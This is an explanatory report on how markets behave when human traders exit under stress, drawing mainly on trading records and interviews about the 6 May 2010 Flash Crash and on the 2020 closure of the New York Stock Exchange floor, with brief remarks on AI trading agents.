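# What happens to AI agent ecosystems when human participants exit under stress

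## Markets, trading programs and the ways people leave

Computer programs do much of the buying and selling in today's financial markets, and companies are building AI agents (programs that use a learned model to pursue a goal over many steps) to shop and pay on people's behalf. People still buy and sell in these systems, supervise the programs that do it for them, and can switch those programs off. When prices fall suddenly or orders flood in, some of these people leave and others cannot act in time. Human exit means that people stop taking part as counterparties (the other side of a deal), stop acting as supervisors, or cannot keep up with events.

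Economists and regulators have studied what happens when people leave under stress mostly in financial markets, partly because exchanges record every trade and the accounts on both sides. Much of the detail comes from 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices, already down that day, dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

### How an order book works, and how it runs out

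Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders who can wait add a limit order to the list, naming a price and a quantity, while those in a hurry send a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available. The bid is the highest price any buyer on the list will pay, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the bid-ask spread is the difference between them. Market depth is the quantity of orders waiting near the current price. Traders can cancel a limit order any time before someone accepts it, so depth can disappear without any trades.

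A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices. It might buy at 99 from someone who wants to sell now and sell at 101 to someone who arrives ten minutes later. In between, the price could fall, so the market maker has an inventory limit, the largest position it will hold before it stops buying or starts selling.

Suppose three market makers, A, B and C, bid 99, 98 and 97 for a share. Each bids for 10 units, the most it will hold. The lowest ask is 101, so the spread is 2. A pension fund that is willing to own the share for years at the right price has an order to buy 20 units at 90. The lowest bid is one cent, entered as a formality. A seller then sends a market order for 100 units.

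| Buyer | Price | Units bought | Units still to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker A | 99 | 10 | 90 |
| Market maker B | 98 | 10 | 80 |
| Market maker C | 97 | 10 | 70 |
| Pension fund | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| Formal bid | 0.01 | 50 | 0 |

The price has collapsed without any news about the company. Only 20 of the 100 units have gone to a fundamental buyer, one that buys to hold rather than to resell within the day. The market makers can hold no more and will soon resell their 30 units. With ten minutes to think, the fund's managers might have bought all 70 units at 90. If A had cancelled its bid just before the order arrived, 60 units instead of 50 would have sold for a cent, which gives B and C a reason to cancel too.

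In real markets, an exit can be even larger relative to what intermediaries hold. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied every trade in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, on 6 May 2010 and the three days before it. That market has no formally designated market makers, so they counted accounts as intermediaries if they traded often, kept their positions small during the day and ended it with almost no net position. The 16 most active, which they call High Frequency Traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower intermediaries never held more than about 1,500. On the afternoon of 6 May, one mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 contracts.

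That comparison somewhat overstates the mismatch, since an intermediary can handle many times its limit as long as it keeps finding buyers. The gap between what fundamental sellers sold and what fundamental buyers bought is a better measure. Kirilenko and colleagues put it at roughly 30,000 contracts in the minutes before the crash, still several times what the intermediaries would hold. They inferred the limits from the largest positions they saw, so the true limits may be higher. But the intermediaries held no more under extreme selling pressure than on the ordinary days before, as one would expect if the limits were real.

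### From a duty to quote to a choice

Before order books spread, most trading went through a few large market makers who published their prices, which everyone else could only accept or decline. *Limit Order Books* (2010) compares this arrangement to ticket touts. The market maker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange was a specialist, who had privileges of time and place and owed duties in return. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for public comment by the US securities regulator, distinguishes affirmative duties, such as always displaying good prices for both buying and selling, from negative ones, such as not trading against other people's quotes in a way that moves the price.

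Automation changed this within a few years. The New York exchange traded its listed shares mostly by hand until October 2006. Its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, and the number of daily trades in those shares rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009. The SEC wrote that by then firms trading with their own money had largely replaced the specialists. Many were high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms whose programs trade very often, hold small positions and end the day with positions near zero. Estimates typically put HFTs at half or more of all US share volume.

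A market-making program at such a firm fills the order book with bids and asks at several prices and may cancel 90 per cent or more of them, often within a second. The firm generally has no duty to keep quoting. It also tends to have no customers of its own, and the SEC thought this mattered: the older dealers who traded away from the exchange had few formal duties either, but their customers could press them to keep dealing on a bad day. In January 2010, less than four months before the crash, the regulator was asking whether the new firms' orders amounted to "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed". (Liquidity is the ability to trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much.)

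After the crash, some in the industry looked back fondly on stricter obligations. "In the old days, the specialist obligation was quite stringent," a former Bear Stearns trading executive said in InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* But in 2010 some market makers in shares still had a duty to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. On 6 May some of them met it with stub quotes, which are prices so far from the market that nobody expects to trade at them. Trades took place at one cent and at $100,000 as a result, according to the regulators' joint report, as summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The one-cent bid in the table above therefore has a precedent.

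The programs also traded differently from the old specialists, not just faster. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Kirilenko and colleagues report that high-frequency traders bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell, whereas a traditional market maker buys from people who are selling and waits for the price to recover.

### Two things called an automated market maker

The phrase "automated market maker" can mean a market-making program like those just described, which a firm runs and can withdraw. In cryptocurrency trading it usually means a liquidity pool, which holds two assets and uses a formula to set the price between them. The most common formula keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If a pool holds 100 tokens and 10,000 dollars, the product is 1,000,000 and the starting price is 100 dollars per token. Ignoring fees, if someone sells 100 tokens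 to the pool, it then holds 200 tokens, so its dollars must fall to 5,000. The seller receives 5,000 dollars, an average of 50 per token, and the next small sale will bring about 25 dollars per token.

Such a pool has no inventory limit and accepts every trade, but it pays less and less as people sell. Depositors own its tokens and dollars, so they can still withdraw them. If they withdraw half of each before the sale, the same 100 tokens bring in only about 3,333 dollars.

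### What an AI agent adds

The mutual fund group's selling program on 6 May followed a rule to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Anyone who knew the rule and the volume could have worked out the next order. The designers of a rule-based program decide in advance when it will sell and when it will stop.

AI trading agents differ from conventional trading algorithms in their adaptability and understanding of context, both of which come from processing ordinary language, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and describes a common loop in which the agent takes in news, prices and charts, consults a memory of earlier decisions, reasons towards a trade, places the order and adjusts to the result. Such an agent could stop trading, or carry on, for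 reasons that nobody wrote down beforehand. It can also adjust to other agents. In the experimental markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), one language model appeared to reason about what the others would do, and it made more money but with larger price swings.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though "that could change quickly". In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that human traders think agentic traders are "a long way off" because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The strongest evidence about real crashes therefore concerns the older kind of program.

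Research on the newer kind of trading program often relies on backtests, which run an agent against past prices. In an ordinary backtest, the agent's own orders do not move the price and no counterparty can leave, so the results show little about exit. Reporting is incomplete even on simpler points. Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs for 47 of the 80 systems whose trading decisions researchers had tested in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market.

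### Three kinds of human exit

People may stop trading. Many US brokers send small investors' orders to firms that take the other side of the trade instead of passing the order to an exchange. According to MarketWatch's summary, many of these firms began sending most or all of the orders to the public exchanges on 6 May. Routing software may have made some of that switch automatically, without a new decision by a person. Either way, the programs still trading on the exchanges faced more sell orders just as there were fewer buyers.

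Supervisors may stop watching their programs or switch them off. Switching a program off removes every order it would have placed. During the crash, many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved past preset thresholds, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. They worried that the price data were wrong, that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with half a position, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely.

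An unsupervised program has the opposite effect, because it keeps sending orders. The mutual fund group had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using some manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May the volume-only program sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes, and it was still selling as prices recovered. Market conditions also differed, so the lack of human judgement does not explain the whole difference in speed. The sale could have happened this way even if staff were watching, because the group had left price out of the program's instructions before the sale began.

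People who are willing to act may also be unable to keep up. Some firms went back to trading by hand and found that they could cover only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. At the worst moment the E-mini fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, which gave a fund manager hardly any time to notice the fall, let alone approve a purchase.

The distinction matters because what brings people back depends on why they left. A buyer who has chosen to stay out may return if the price falls far enough. A lower price won't restart a program that its supervisor has switched off, and may well persuade the supervisor to leave it off. Someone who cannot keep up needs time, and a fast fall in price leaves them less of it. The remaining agents see the same thin order book in all three cases. Investigators have trouble telling the cases apart even afterwards. According to the official account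 of 6 May, fundamental buyers, and the traders who link the futures and share markets, were "either unable or unwilling" to buy enough.

People and programs can also leave a market separately. When the automatic pauses took effect, programs left the market and people came in, which was the purpose of the pauses. Human exit followed only where those people then decided to stay out. In the E-mini, HFT programs kept trading heavily when there were too few fundamental buyers. Breeden expects human supervision of agents to decrease even in calm times, because having a person in the loop for every action "is unlikely to be realistic".

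### Kinds of evidence

Trading records show who sold to whom and when, and interviews add the reasons people remember. Comparing several shocks, or markets with and without people, helps show whether the 2010 crash was typical, though these markets always differ in other ways. Mathematical models can establish that, under their assumptions, a given feature is enough to make one exit cause the next. Experimenters can change one feature of a laboratory market at a time, though usually with small stakes. In simulations, researchers can put AI agents through crises that no exchange would allow, but the market is invented. Observations of AI agents dealing with each other outside finance are closer to everyday use, but the results may not carry over to a market crash.

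## The crash of 6 May 2010 in trading records and interviews

On the morning of 6 May 2010, traders were worried that the Greek government might fail to pay its debts. Insurance against default by Greece and several other European countries became more expensive, investors moved money into US government bonds, and by mid-afternoon the Dow Jones average of 30 large American companies was down about 2.5 per cent.

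Buy orders waiting in the order book for E-mini futures also fell, from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, before the mutual fund group began its large sale. These figures come from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser on how regulators reconstructed the day. Traders would have had trouble noticing the decline, because the exchange showed them only the orders within ten price steps of the last trade, and depth within about 0.1 per cent of the current price held steady through the morning and most of the afternoon. The spread stayed narrow too. The missing orders were at lower prices, where a big sale would need them. Berman did not say whose orders they had been, or whether people or programs had cancelled them.

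### From 2:32 to 3:08

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with the E-mini at 1,127.75, the fund group's program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The group owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a further fall. The regulators' joint report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, lists the first buyers as HFTs and other intermediaries, fundamental buyers, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, bought E-mini contracts and simultaneously sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades moved selling pressure from the futures market to the share market.

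Buy orders fell faster from about 2:30, reaching 15,000 contracts by 2:40, according to Berman. The HFTs had bought several thousand contracts early in the decline. Shortly before the bottom, they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, meaning they accepted other traders' bids instead of posting an offer and waiting. So for a short time, the programs that had been buying from the fund group were competing with it for the same few bids.

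By 2:45:27 the price was down to 1,070, a fall of 5.1 per cent in thirteen and a half minutes. Within about a second a cascade of orders took it to 1,056, another 1.3 per cent. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. The fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, or 2,600 a minute. At that pace it would have used up the remaining buy orders by itself in 24 seconds.

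At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini. A safeguard called Stop Logic takes effect when the next trade would move the price by more than 6 index points, and this one would have moved it by 6.5. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then held an auction, as it does at the start of each day, and trading resumed at 1,056.75. The price wavered for another five seconds and began to climb at 2:45:38. By 3:06 it had reached 1,123.75, almost where it had been when the sale began. Individual shares had gone through a separate crisis, and most were back to normal prices by 3:08.

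The fund group's program sold its last 40,000 contracts between the reopening and 2:51, while the price was rising. It sold roughly 7,000 a minute, more than twice its rate while the price was falling. The speed of the sale therefore can't explain the crash on its own, and the number of buyers mattered at least as much.

### How volume sped up the sale

In the three days before the crash, about 5,900 E-mini contracts traded in an average minute. At 9 per cent of that volume, or about 530 contracts a minute, the same program would have needed roughly two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it finished in 19 minutes under the same rule because volume was much higher.

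A rule like this uses volume to measure how much selling a market can take. That works tolerably well as long as higher volume means that more people want to own the contracts. But a sale from one intermediary to another adds as much to volume as a sale to a pension fund, even though the intermediary that buys the contract wants to get rid of it within minutes.

In a December 2010 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues reported that HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the last 14 seconds before the pause. This was about 49 per cent of all volume, yet the HFTs' combined net position changed by only about 200 contracts. They called this a "hot potato" effect, in which intermediaries pass the same position among themselves, so that volume is high but little of it reaches a lasting holder. They attributed it to the absence of the HFTs' usual counterparties,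 which left the HFTs to trade with each other.

Hot-potato trading and a volume-based selling rule can reinforce each other. The fund group's program sells a contract to an HFT, which soon resells it to another HFT to reduce its position, and the second HFT does the same. Each resale adds to the minute's volume. In the next minute the program sells 9 per cent of that larger volume, which gives the HFTs more contracts to pass around.

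How strong this loop is depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose that everyone else's trading comes to a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands a fixed number of times within the minute, counting the first sale. The program would then sell these amounts:

| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 2 | Sold in minute 10 |
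|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 900 | 1,710 | 5,862 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 13,038 |

The tipping point is just above 11, because 9 per cent of 11.1 is one. Below it, the program's sales level off, though perhaps at a very high rate. Above it, each contract sold causes the program to sell more than one further contract in the next minute, and sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

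The E-mini was probably well below the tipping point for most of the crash. In the draft, Kirilenko and colleagues judged that about 20 per cent of trading came from fundamental buyers and sellers and the rest from intermediation. A contract that reaches a lasting buyer in five trades has ten buying and selling sides, two of which are fundamental, so 20 per cent corresponds to about five changes of hands. Volume during the fall gives a similar figure. If the program kept to its 9 per cent, its 35,000 contracts imply a total volume of about 390,000, roughly five times the 80,000 or so that fundamental sellers sold on balance. Both estimates are rough. At five changes of hands, the program sells about two-thirds faster than it would if every contract went straight to a lasting holder, which makes a fall worse but does not make the selling accelerate without limit.

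The 14-second burst of trading just before the pause can't have pushed the price down much through the selling program either. The program aimed to sell nine per cent of the previous minute's volume, so the burst's 27,000 contracts would have added about 2,400 to its sales. Because the burst ended about a second before the pause, most of that extra selling would have come after trading resumed, when the price was rising.

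There are other reasons for caution about the hot-potato account. HFTs always trade a great deal for a small change in position. On the days before the crash they traded about 820,000 contracts a day and finished with a net position close to zero. The draft did compare the crash with those days, and found that the ratio of volume to net change in position was unusually high during the crash. But a 49 per cent share of volume doesn't mean that HFTs traded mostly with each other. If buyers and sellers had met at random, HFTs would have been on both sides of only about a quarter of trades, up from about an eighth on an ordinary day. The true share may have been higher. The version published in 2017 has no hot-potato analysis, perhaps only because it addressed a narrower question.

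None of this affects Berman's conclusion that neither volume nor a narrow spread is necessarily a good sign of liquidity. On 6 May the E-mini's volume was more than twice that of the days before, and its spread stayed very tight even as prices fell fast, yet by 2:45 its order book had almost no bids.

### Which traders changed their behaviour

Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's confidential records to sort the roughly 15,000 accounts by how they traded. For each trade, the records showed the account on each side, the time to the nearest second, and which side had accepted the other's waiting order.

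An account counted as an intermediary if it met three conditions over the three days before the crash. It had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days, and its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume. During the day, its position could typically differ from that final level by no more than 0.5 per cent of its volume. The 16 busiest intermediaries were classed as High Frequency Traders (HFTs) and the rest as Market Makers. The average HFT traded about 30 times as often as the average Market Maker.

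Fundamental Buyers and Sellers were accounts whose position at the end of a day was at least 15 per cent of their trading volume that day. Small Traders traded fewer than ten contracts. The remaining accounts formed a mixed group called Opportunistic Traders, which probably included the arbitrageurs.

| Group | Accounts, 3–5 May (daily average) | Accounts, 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
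|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 15 | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 189 | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,013 | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,088 | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 3,504 | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,065 | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

High-frequency traders traded more than 1,455,000 contracts on 6 May, up from about 820,000 a day, but their share of volume fell because other traders increased their trading by a larger percentage.

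At their largest positions, the two kinds of intermediary could have held only about 5,500 contracts between them, or 7 per cent of the fund group's order. At 2,600 contracts a minute, the program alone would have used up that capacity in about two minutes if the intermediaries had found no buyers. But Opportunistic Traders bought most of the contracts that fundamental sellers sold beyond what fundamental buyers bought. Kirilenko and colleagues think these traders could do so because they were selling shares against the futures they bought.

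The sorting method can miss traders who left the market. The researchers fixed the list of intermediaries before 6 May, so an intermediary that panicked that afternoon still counted as one. But they sorted fundamental traders by what those traders did on 6 May itself, so a pension fund that would normally have bought but stayed out doesn't appear as a missing Fundamental Buyer, and may not appear at all. The researchers also lacked data on orders that never led to a trade, so they could not observe anyone cancelling a bid.

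To test whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in each group's holdings in every second with the change in price in that second and the 20 seconds before. On the three ordinary days, HFTs bought about 32 contracts for each quarter of an index point that the price rose in the same second, and sold as many when it fell. Market Makers did the reverse, buying about 14 contracts for each quarter point that the price fell, which cushioned the fall.

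While prices were crashing, the HFTs' pattern was statistically indistinguishable from their usual one, but the Market Makers' pattern showed a statistically significant change. In a model covering all four days, the Market Makers' cushion fell from about 15 contracts per step in normal trading to about one during the crash, and one second after each step down they tended to sell about 11. Their losses gave them a motive to change. According to the 2010 draft, the slower intermediaries lost significant sums in the crash while the HFTs did better than on the days before, and about half of the slower ones closed their positions and left the market after the pause.

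The fastest programs stayed and many of the slower intermediaries, the Market Makers, left. The evidence that the Market Makers changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the HFTs did not. In the 2010 draft, the researchers thought that the Market Makers had not altered their strategies much during the fall, but they reversed that view after a formal comparison. They found no evidence that the HFTs changed during the fall, but it lasted only 808 seconds and the model explained only about 2 per cent of the second-by-second variation in the HFTs' holdings, so it could have missed a real change. The HFTs' behaviour did shift during the recovery, when they started to sell into rising prices instead of buying.

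Even if the HFTs' programs did exactly what they did every day, they could have hurt the seller more than usual. A program that sells just ahead of a falling price does little harm when many others are waiting to buy, but much more when those buyers have left. In the 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that HFTs did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse.

### Who bought after five seconds

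Fundamental Buyers and Opportunistic Traders turned the price around. According to the 2010 draft, they bought aggressively once trading resumed, though the figures show something less dramatic than a crowd of buyers rushing back in.

In the 13 minutes of the fall, fundamental sellers sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. In the 23 minutes of the recovery, each side traded more than 110,000. Moderate changes on both sides brought the two rates level, as fundamental selling slowed from about 6,200 contracts per minute to 4,800 and fundamental buying rose from about 3,800 to 4,800.

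These buyers had also been active during the fall, buying about ten times as much in those 13 minutes as in the same minutes of the previous three days. But fundamental sellers were selling about 15 times as much as usual. Over the fall as a whole, the E-mini's lasting buyers stayed in the market but failed to keep up with the surge in selling. According to the draft, they were missing only at the end, in the seconds when HFTs were trading heavily with one another.

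Whether people or programs did the buying is harder to establish, because the records identify accounts, and a long-term investor's account may buy through a program. CME Group, which owns the exchange, similarly wrote in a paper on algorithmic trading that such a system needs no human intervention once it is running, although close monitoring is desirable.

The price turned ten seconds after the pause began, which makes programs more likely than people to have started the recovery. In those ten seconds, a person would have had to notice the pause, decide that the fall was a mistake and enter an order. Somebody who had watched the price drop for 13 minutes with an order ready could have done it, but a fund manager who had to ask for approval could not. The recovery took another 20 minutes, long enough for more people to join in. Programs and a few alert traders seem likely to have bought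 first, followed by people who took longer to decide. This is an inference from the timing, and the trading records neither confirm it nor rule it out.

The effect of the pause itself is also uncertain. It stopped the selling program and the HFTs at the same moment, while new orders could still come in, and it replaced the race for the last few bids with an auction. The price began to rise almost at once. But this was one pause in one market, and the price may have been low enough to attract buyers anyway.

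In the draft, Kirilenko and colleagues suggested three reasons why fundamental buyers took so long to buy. Some may have been unable to tell whether the price was falling because of bad economic news or because of a shortage of buyers in one market. Buyers seeking short-term gain may already have bought a lot as the price fell. Others who wanted to offset their risk in another market may have found that market too volatile or its systems too slow. The researchers could not test these ideas without data from all the other markets. Only the first explanation depends on human judgement. A program would also have faced the limit on positions in the second and the breakdown in connections between markets in the third.

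### The second crisis

While the E-mini recovered, many individual shares were still collapsing. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and their programs made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Investors place such orders to protect themselves against a slow decline, but on 6 May the orders triggered sales in a market with hardly any buyers.

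The SEC needed a dedicated team for three months to gather comparable order-book data on shares, because each exchange kept its records in its own format. Berman's team then analyzed the data minute by minute, because the exchanges' clocks were not synchronized closely enough for shorter intervals. It found that shares also had a liquidity crisis, which followed the E-mini's crisis and did not trigger it.

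Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Nearly 500,000 shares changed hands in the minute of the low. Berman calculated that buyers with $25 million between them could have bought that many shares at the 23 per cent discount. No such buyers came forward, and within five minutes the price had risen by more than a quarter. He said a technical fault might have caused a sudden drop, but he could not understand how the fall could go on for several minutes while nobody bought.

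To find out why, SEC teams totalling 20 or more people spent June, July and the first half of August interviewing market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers, asset managers, the firms that trade against small investors' orders, and the exchanges at length. They spoke to the buying or selling firms in many of the absurd trades.

The investigators expected to hear about technical problems between exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in many shares when prices hit certain bands, and other exchanges had stopped sending orders to Arca, the New York Stock Exchange's sister exchange. The traders mostly dismissed both explanations because they had their own systems for sending orders directly to each exchange. Some had noticed delays in the public price feed, but most used private feeds.

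Firms described automatic pauses in their trading and hesitation over restarting. Prices had moved so fast that firms hit the limits they had set on positions, risk, losses and computer capacity. People feared an unknown catastrophe and also doubted the data. They could not trade if the data were wrong, and even if the data were right, Berman reported, "they didn't necessarily want to continue trading".

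Every firm had its own automatic pause, and the pauses started and ended at different times. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, so that nobody can see properly. A firm that restarted early would have had few others to trade with and would have faced all the waiting sell orders, so each firm had a reason to let others restart first.

There is some reason to believe the traders, even though they were explaining themselves to a regulator months later and had an interest in sounding careful rather than panicked. The investigators had expected a different story, and many firms gave them much the same reasons. The Procter & Gamble trades also fit the traders' accounts, since it is hard to see why anyone confident in the data would have passed up that price.

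High-frequency traders behaved differently in shares than in the E-mini. A group of 17 such firms accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the dollar volume in shares on 6 May, about the same as on the days around it. About half of their orders added liquidity and half used it up. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they moved from balanced trading to aggressive selling, much as other traders did. After 2:45 their activity dropped considerably. Berman did not explain how much of that drop came from automatic limits and how much from people's decisions.

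### How much of this was human exit

The clearest case of human exit was in shares after 2:45 p.m. Trading programs had already stopped on limits that people had set in calmer times. Supervisors at the trading firms then kept their systems off, or cut back, because they did not trust what they saw. Their exit also removed the firms as counterparties.

The E-mini data are much weaker evidence that people left. Buy orders dwindled all day, but Berman did not break them down by who placed them. Fundamental buyers bought far more than usual until the last seconds, and the HFTs stayed in the market. The Market Makers whose behaviour changed may have been people, slower programs or both, since Kirilenko and colleagues classified them by their trading pattern alone. The futures crash could have happened without anyone deciding to leave, if programs had reached their limits and sellers had outnumbered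 fundamental buyers.

People who were too slow to take part are the hardest to count, because a list of trades doesn't include them. Berman thought markets might have become so complex and fast that many participants, unlike the most sophisticated firms, could not monitor their own trading properly. He was speaking about firms that trade for a living, and most of their clients would have been slower still.

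The futures price fell first, with a shortage of bids that may or may not have involved human decisions. The speed of that fall then gave share traders a reason to doubt the prices on their screens. If this reading is right, human exit made the second half of the crash much worse but did not start it.

### Disputes over the cause

On the day the joint report came out, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He described skittish markets, bad news from Europe and liquidity that was already drying up when the large sale arrived. The report's critics have mostly challenged its account of the role of that sale.

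Berman conceded part of their case, agreeing that the individual pieces of the sale did not match the price moves neatly and that about half of the contracts sold after 2:45, while the market was recovering. He argued that the sale affected prices through other traders' reactions, which took several minutes to spread. This is plausible, given how quickly intermediaries resell what they buy, but it makes the claim harder to test because the effect of a single order has to be separated from everything else that happened in those minutes.

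Kirilenko and colleagues mention a more direct challenge from Nanex, a market data firm, which argued that the fund group never sent orders that would trade immediately. On that view, the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, so it could not have used up the bids. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who studied the large seller's own trades, found instead that half of its sell orders were limit orders, which waited for buyers, and half were market orders, which traded immediately. That rules out a purely passive seller, but it also means the program sold less aggressively than many accounts of the crash suggest.

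Another group, led by David Easley, found that "order-flow toxicity" was unusually high in the hours before the sale. Order-flow toxicity measures the danger that market makers are trading with people who know more than they do. A market maker facing that danger has reason to bid for smaller quantities, which would fit the slow loss of depth earlier in the day.

Another explanation, from Menkveld and Yueshen's *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), is that cross-market arbitrage broke down. Normally, someone who sells a large number of E-mini contracts in Chicago is in effect selling to buyers in many markets, because arbitrageurs buy the contracts and sell something equivalent elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen show that this can be extremely costly for a large seller who uses a single market.

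Their evidence is that prices for the same thing drifted apart just before the crash. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) describes unusually large price gaps between the E-mini and SPY, and between exchanges for the 31 shares that crashed hardest, seconds before prices fell. For shares in 3M, a manufacturer, the midpoint between bid and ask on one exchange, BATS, moved well away from the midpoints on other exchanges right before the plunge. Yueshen added, in an article for INSEAD Knowledge, which is published by the business school where he worked, that the shares in which arbitrage broke down first were also the first to crash.

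One would expect that order of events if broken arbitrage helped cause the crash, but also if buyers were disappearing from some exchanges slightly sooner than from others, because prices would then drift apart whatever the arbitrageurs did. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

Their account is compatible with the finding that Opportunistic Traders, probably including arbitrageurs, absorbed most of the excess selling in the E-mini during the fall, if arbitrage worked for most of the 13 minutes and failed near the end. An arbitrageur who buys futures in Chicago needs to sell shares or SPY at a known price, so one who doubts the share prices has to stop buying futures. Doubts about share-price data could therefore have removed buyers from the E-mini. The SEC placed the crisis in shares after the one in the E-mini, which counts against this, but a minute-by-minute analysis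 could easily have missed a break of only a few seconds.

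## Comparisons of people and programs in other market shocks

The records of 6 May 2010 do not settle how much people and programs each did. Researchers can tell more from a few other markets, where the data distinguish people from programs or one group left while the other kept trading.

### The New York Stock Exchange without its floor

In March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor after people there tested positive for COVID-19. Programs continued trading while the floor was empty from Monday 23 March, whereas Hurricane Sandy and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had stopped all trading on the exchange. About 80 per cent of the exchange's volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020).

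Two groups had worked on the floor. Floor brokers find counterparties and carry out orders for clients such as investment funds, and they could not trade at all during the closure. Designated market makers, the successors to the specialists, have a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares. They worked remotely through their programs but could no longer take over an auction by hand. An NYSE executive said in Markets Media's *Trading loses color* that a human market maker would not "step in with manual interest if the algo is unable to open a stock". The closure therefore removed the brokers and weakened human supervision of the market makers' programs, but fund managers and other investors could still trade.

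*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares shares listed in New York with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no floor. The pandemic hit both groups, so the researchers tested whether the difference between them changed after the New York floor closed on 23 March. If the spread on a New York share rose from 10 cents to 18 while the spread on its Nasdaq counterpart rose from 10 to 16, this method would attribute 2 cents of the New York increase to the closure and the other 6 to the pandemic.

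They found that the closure widened spreads and increased pricing errors, which are short-lived gaps between a share's price and the value it soon settles at. Pricing errors grew by 2 to 6 per cent, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. This effect is modest, since a 10-cent error would become 10.2 to 10.6 cents.

An early draft, quoted at length in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, placed the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the researchers thought trading was least routine. They later used two partial reopenings to study why people mattered. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the usual number, returned on 26 May, and some designated market makers followed on 17 June, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), a note from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that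 people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch said people also matter because clients can leave a broker some discretion. The reopenings are weaker evidence than the closure because only some people came back, and they worked in masks behind plexiglass.

The floor brokers may also have done some harm in the closing auction. Ordinary investors must send their orders for the auction by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers can enter, change or cancel orders until ten seconds before 4:00. Meanwhile, the exchange publishes a preview of the likely closing price. Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that the preview improved while the floor was closed. At 3:55 it covered 84 per cent of the volume that eventually traded, up from 56 per cent, and the gap between the preview price and the final price shrank by about 31 per cent. Nasdaq's auctions showed no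 significant change, and New York's improvement disappeared when the brokers returned.

Much of that improvement follows from the rules, because with nobody able to send late orders, the preview would have become more accurate whatever happened to the final price. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* applies a tougher test by examining the closing prices themselves. Price moves in New York's closing auction reverse more often than Nasdaq's, which suggests that New York's closing prices are less accurate, and the paper takes the evidence from the closure as support for blaming the late orders. But people also filled orders that the automatic auction could not. SIFMA's *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* gives the association's understanding that more closing orders went unfilled during the closure and were returned to the customer.

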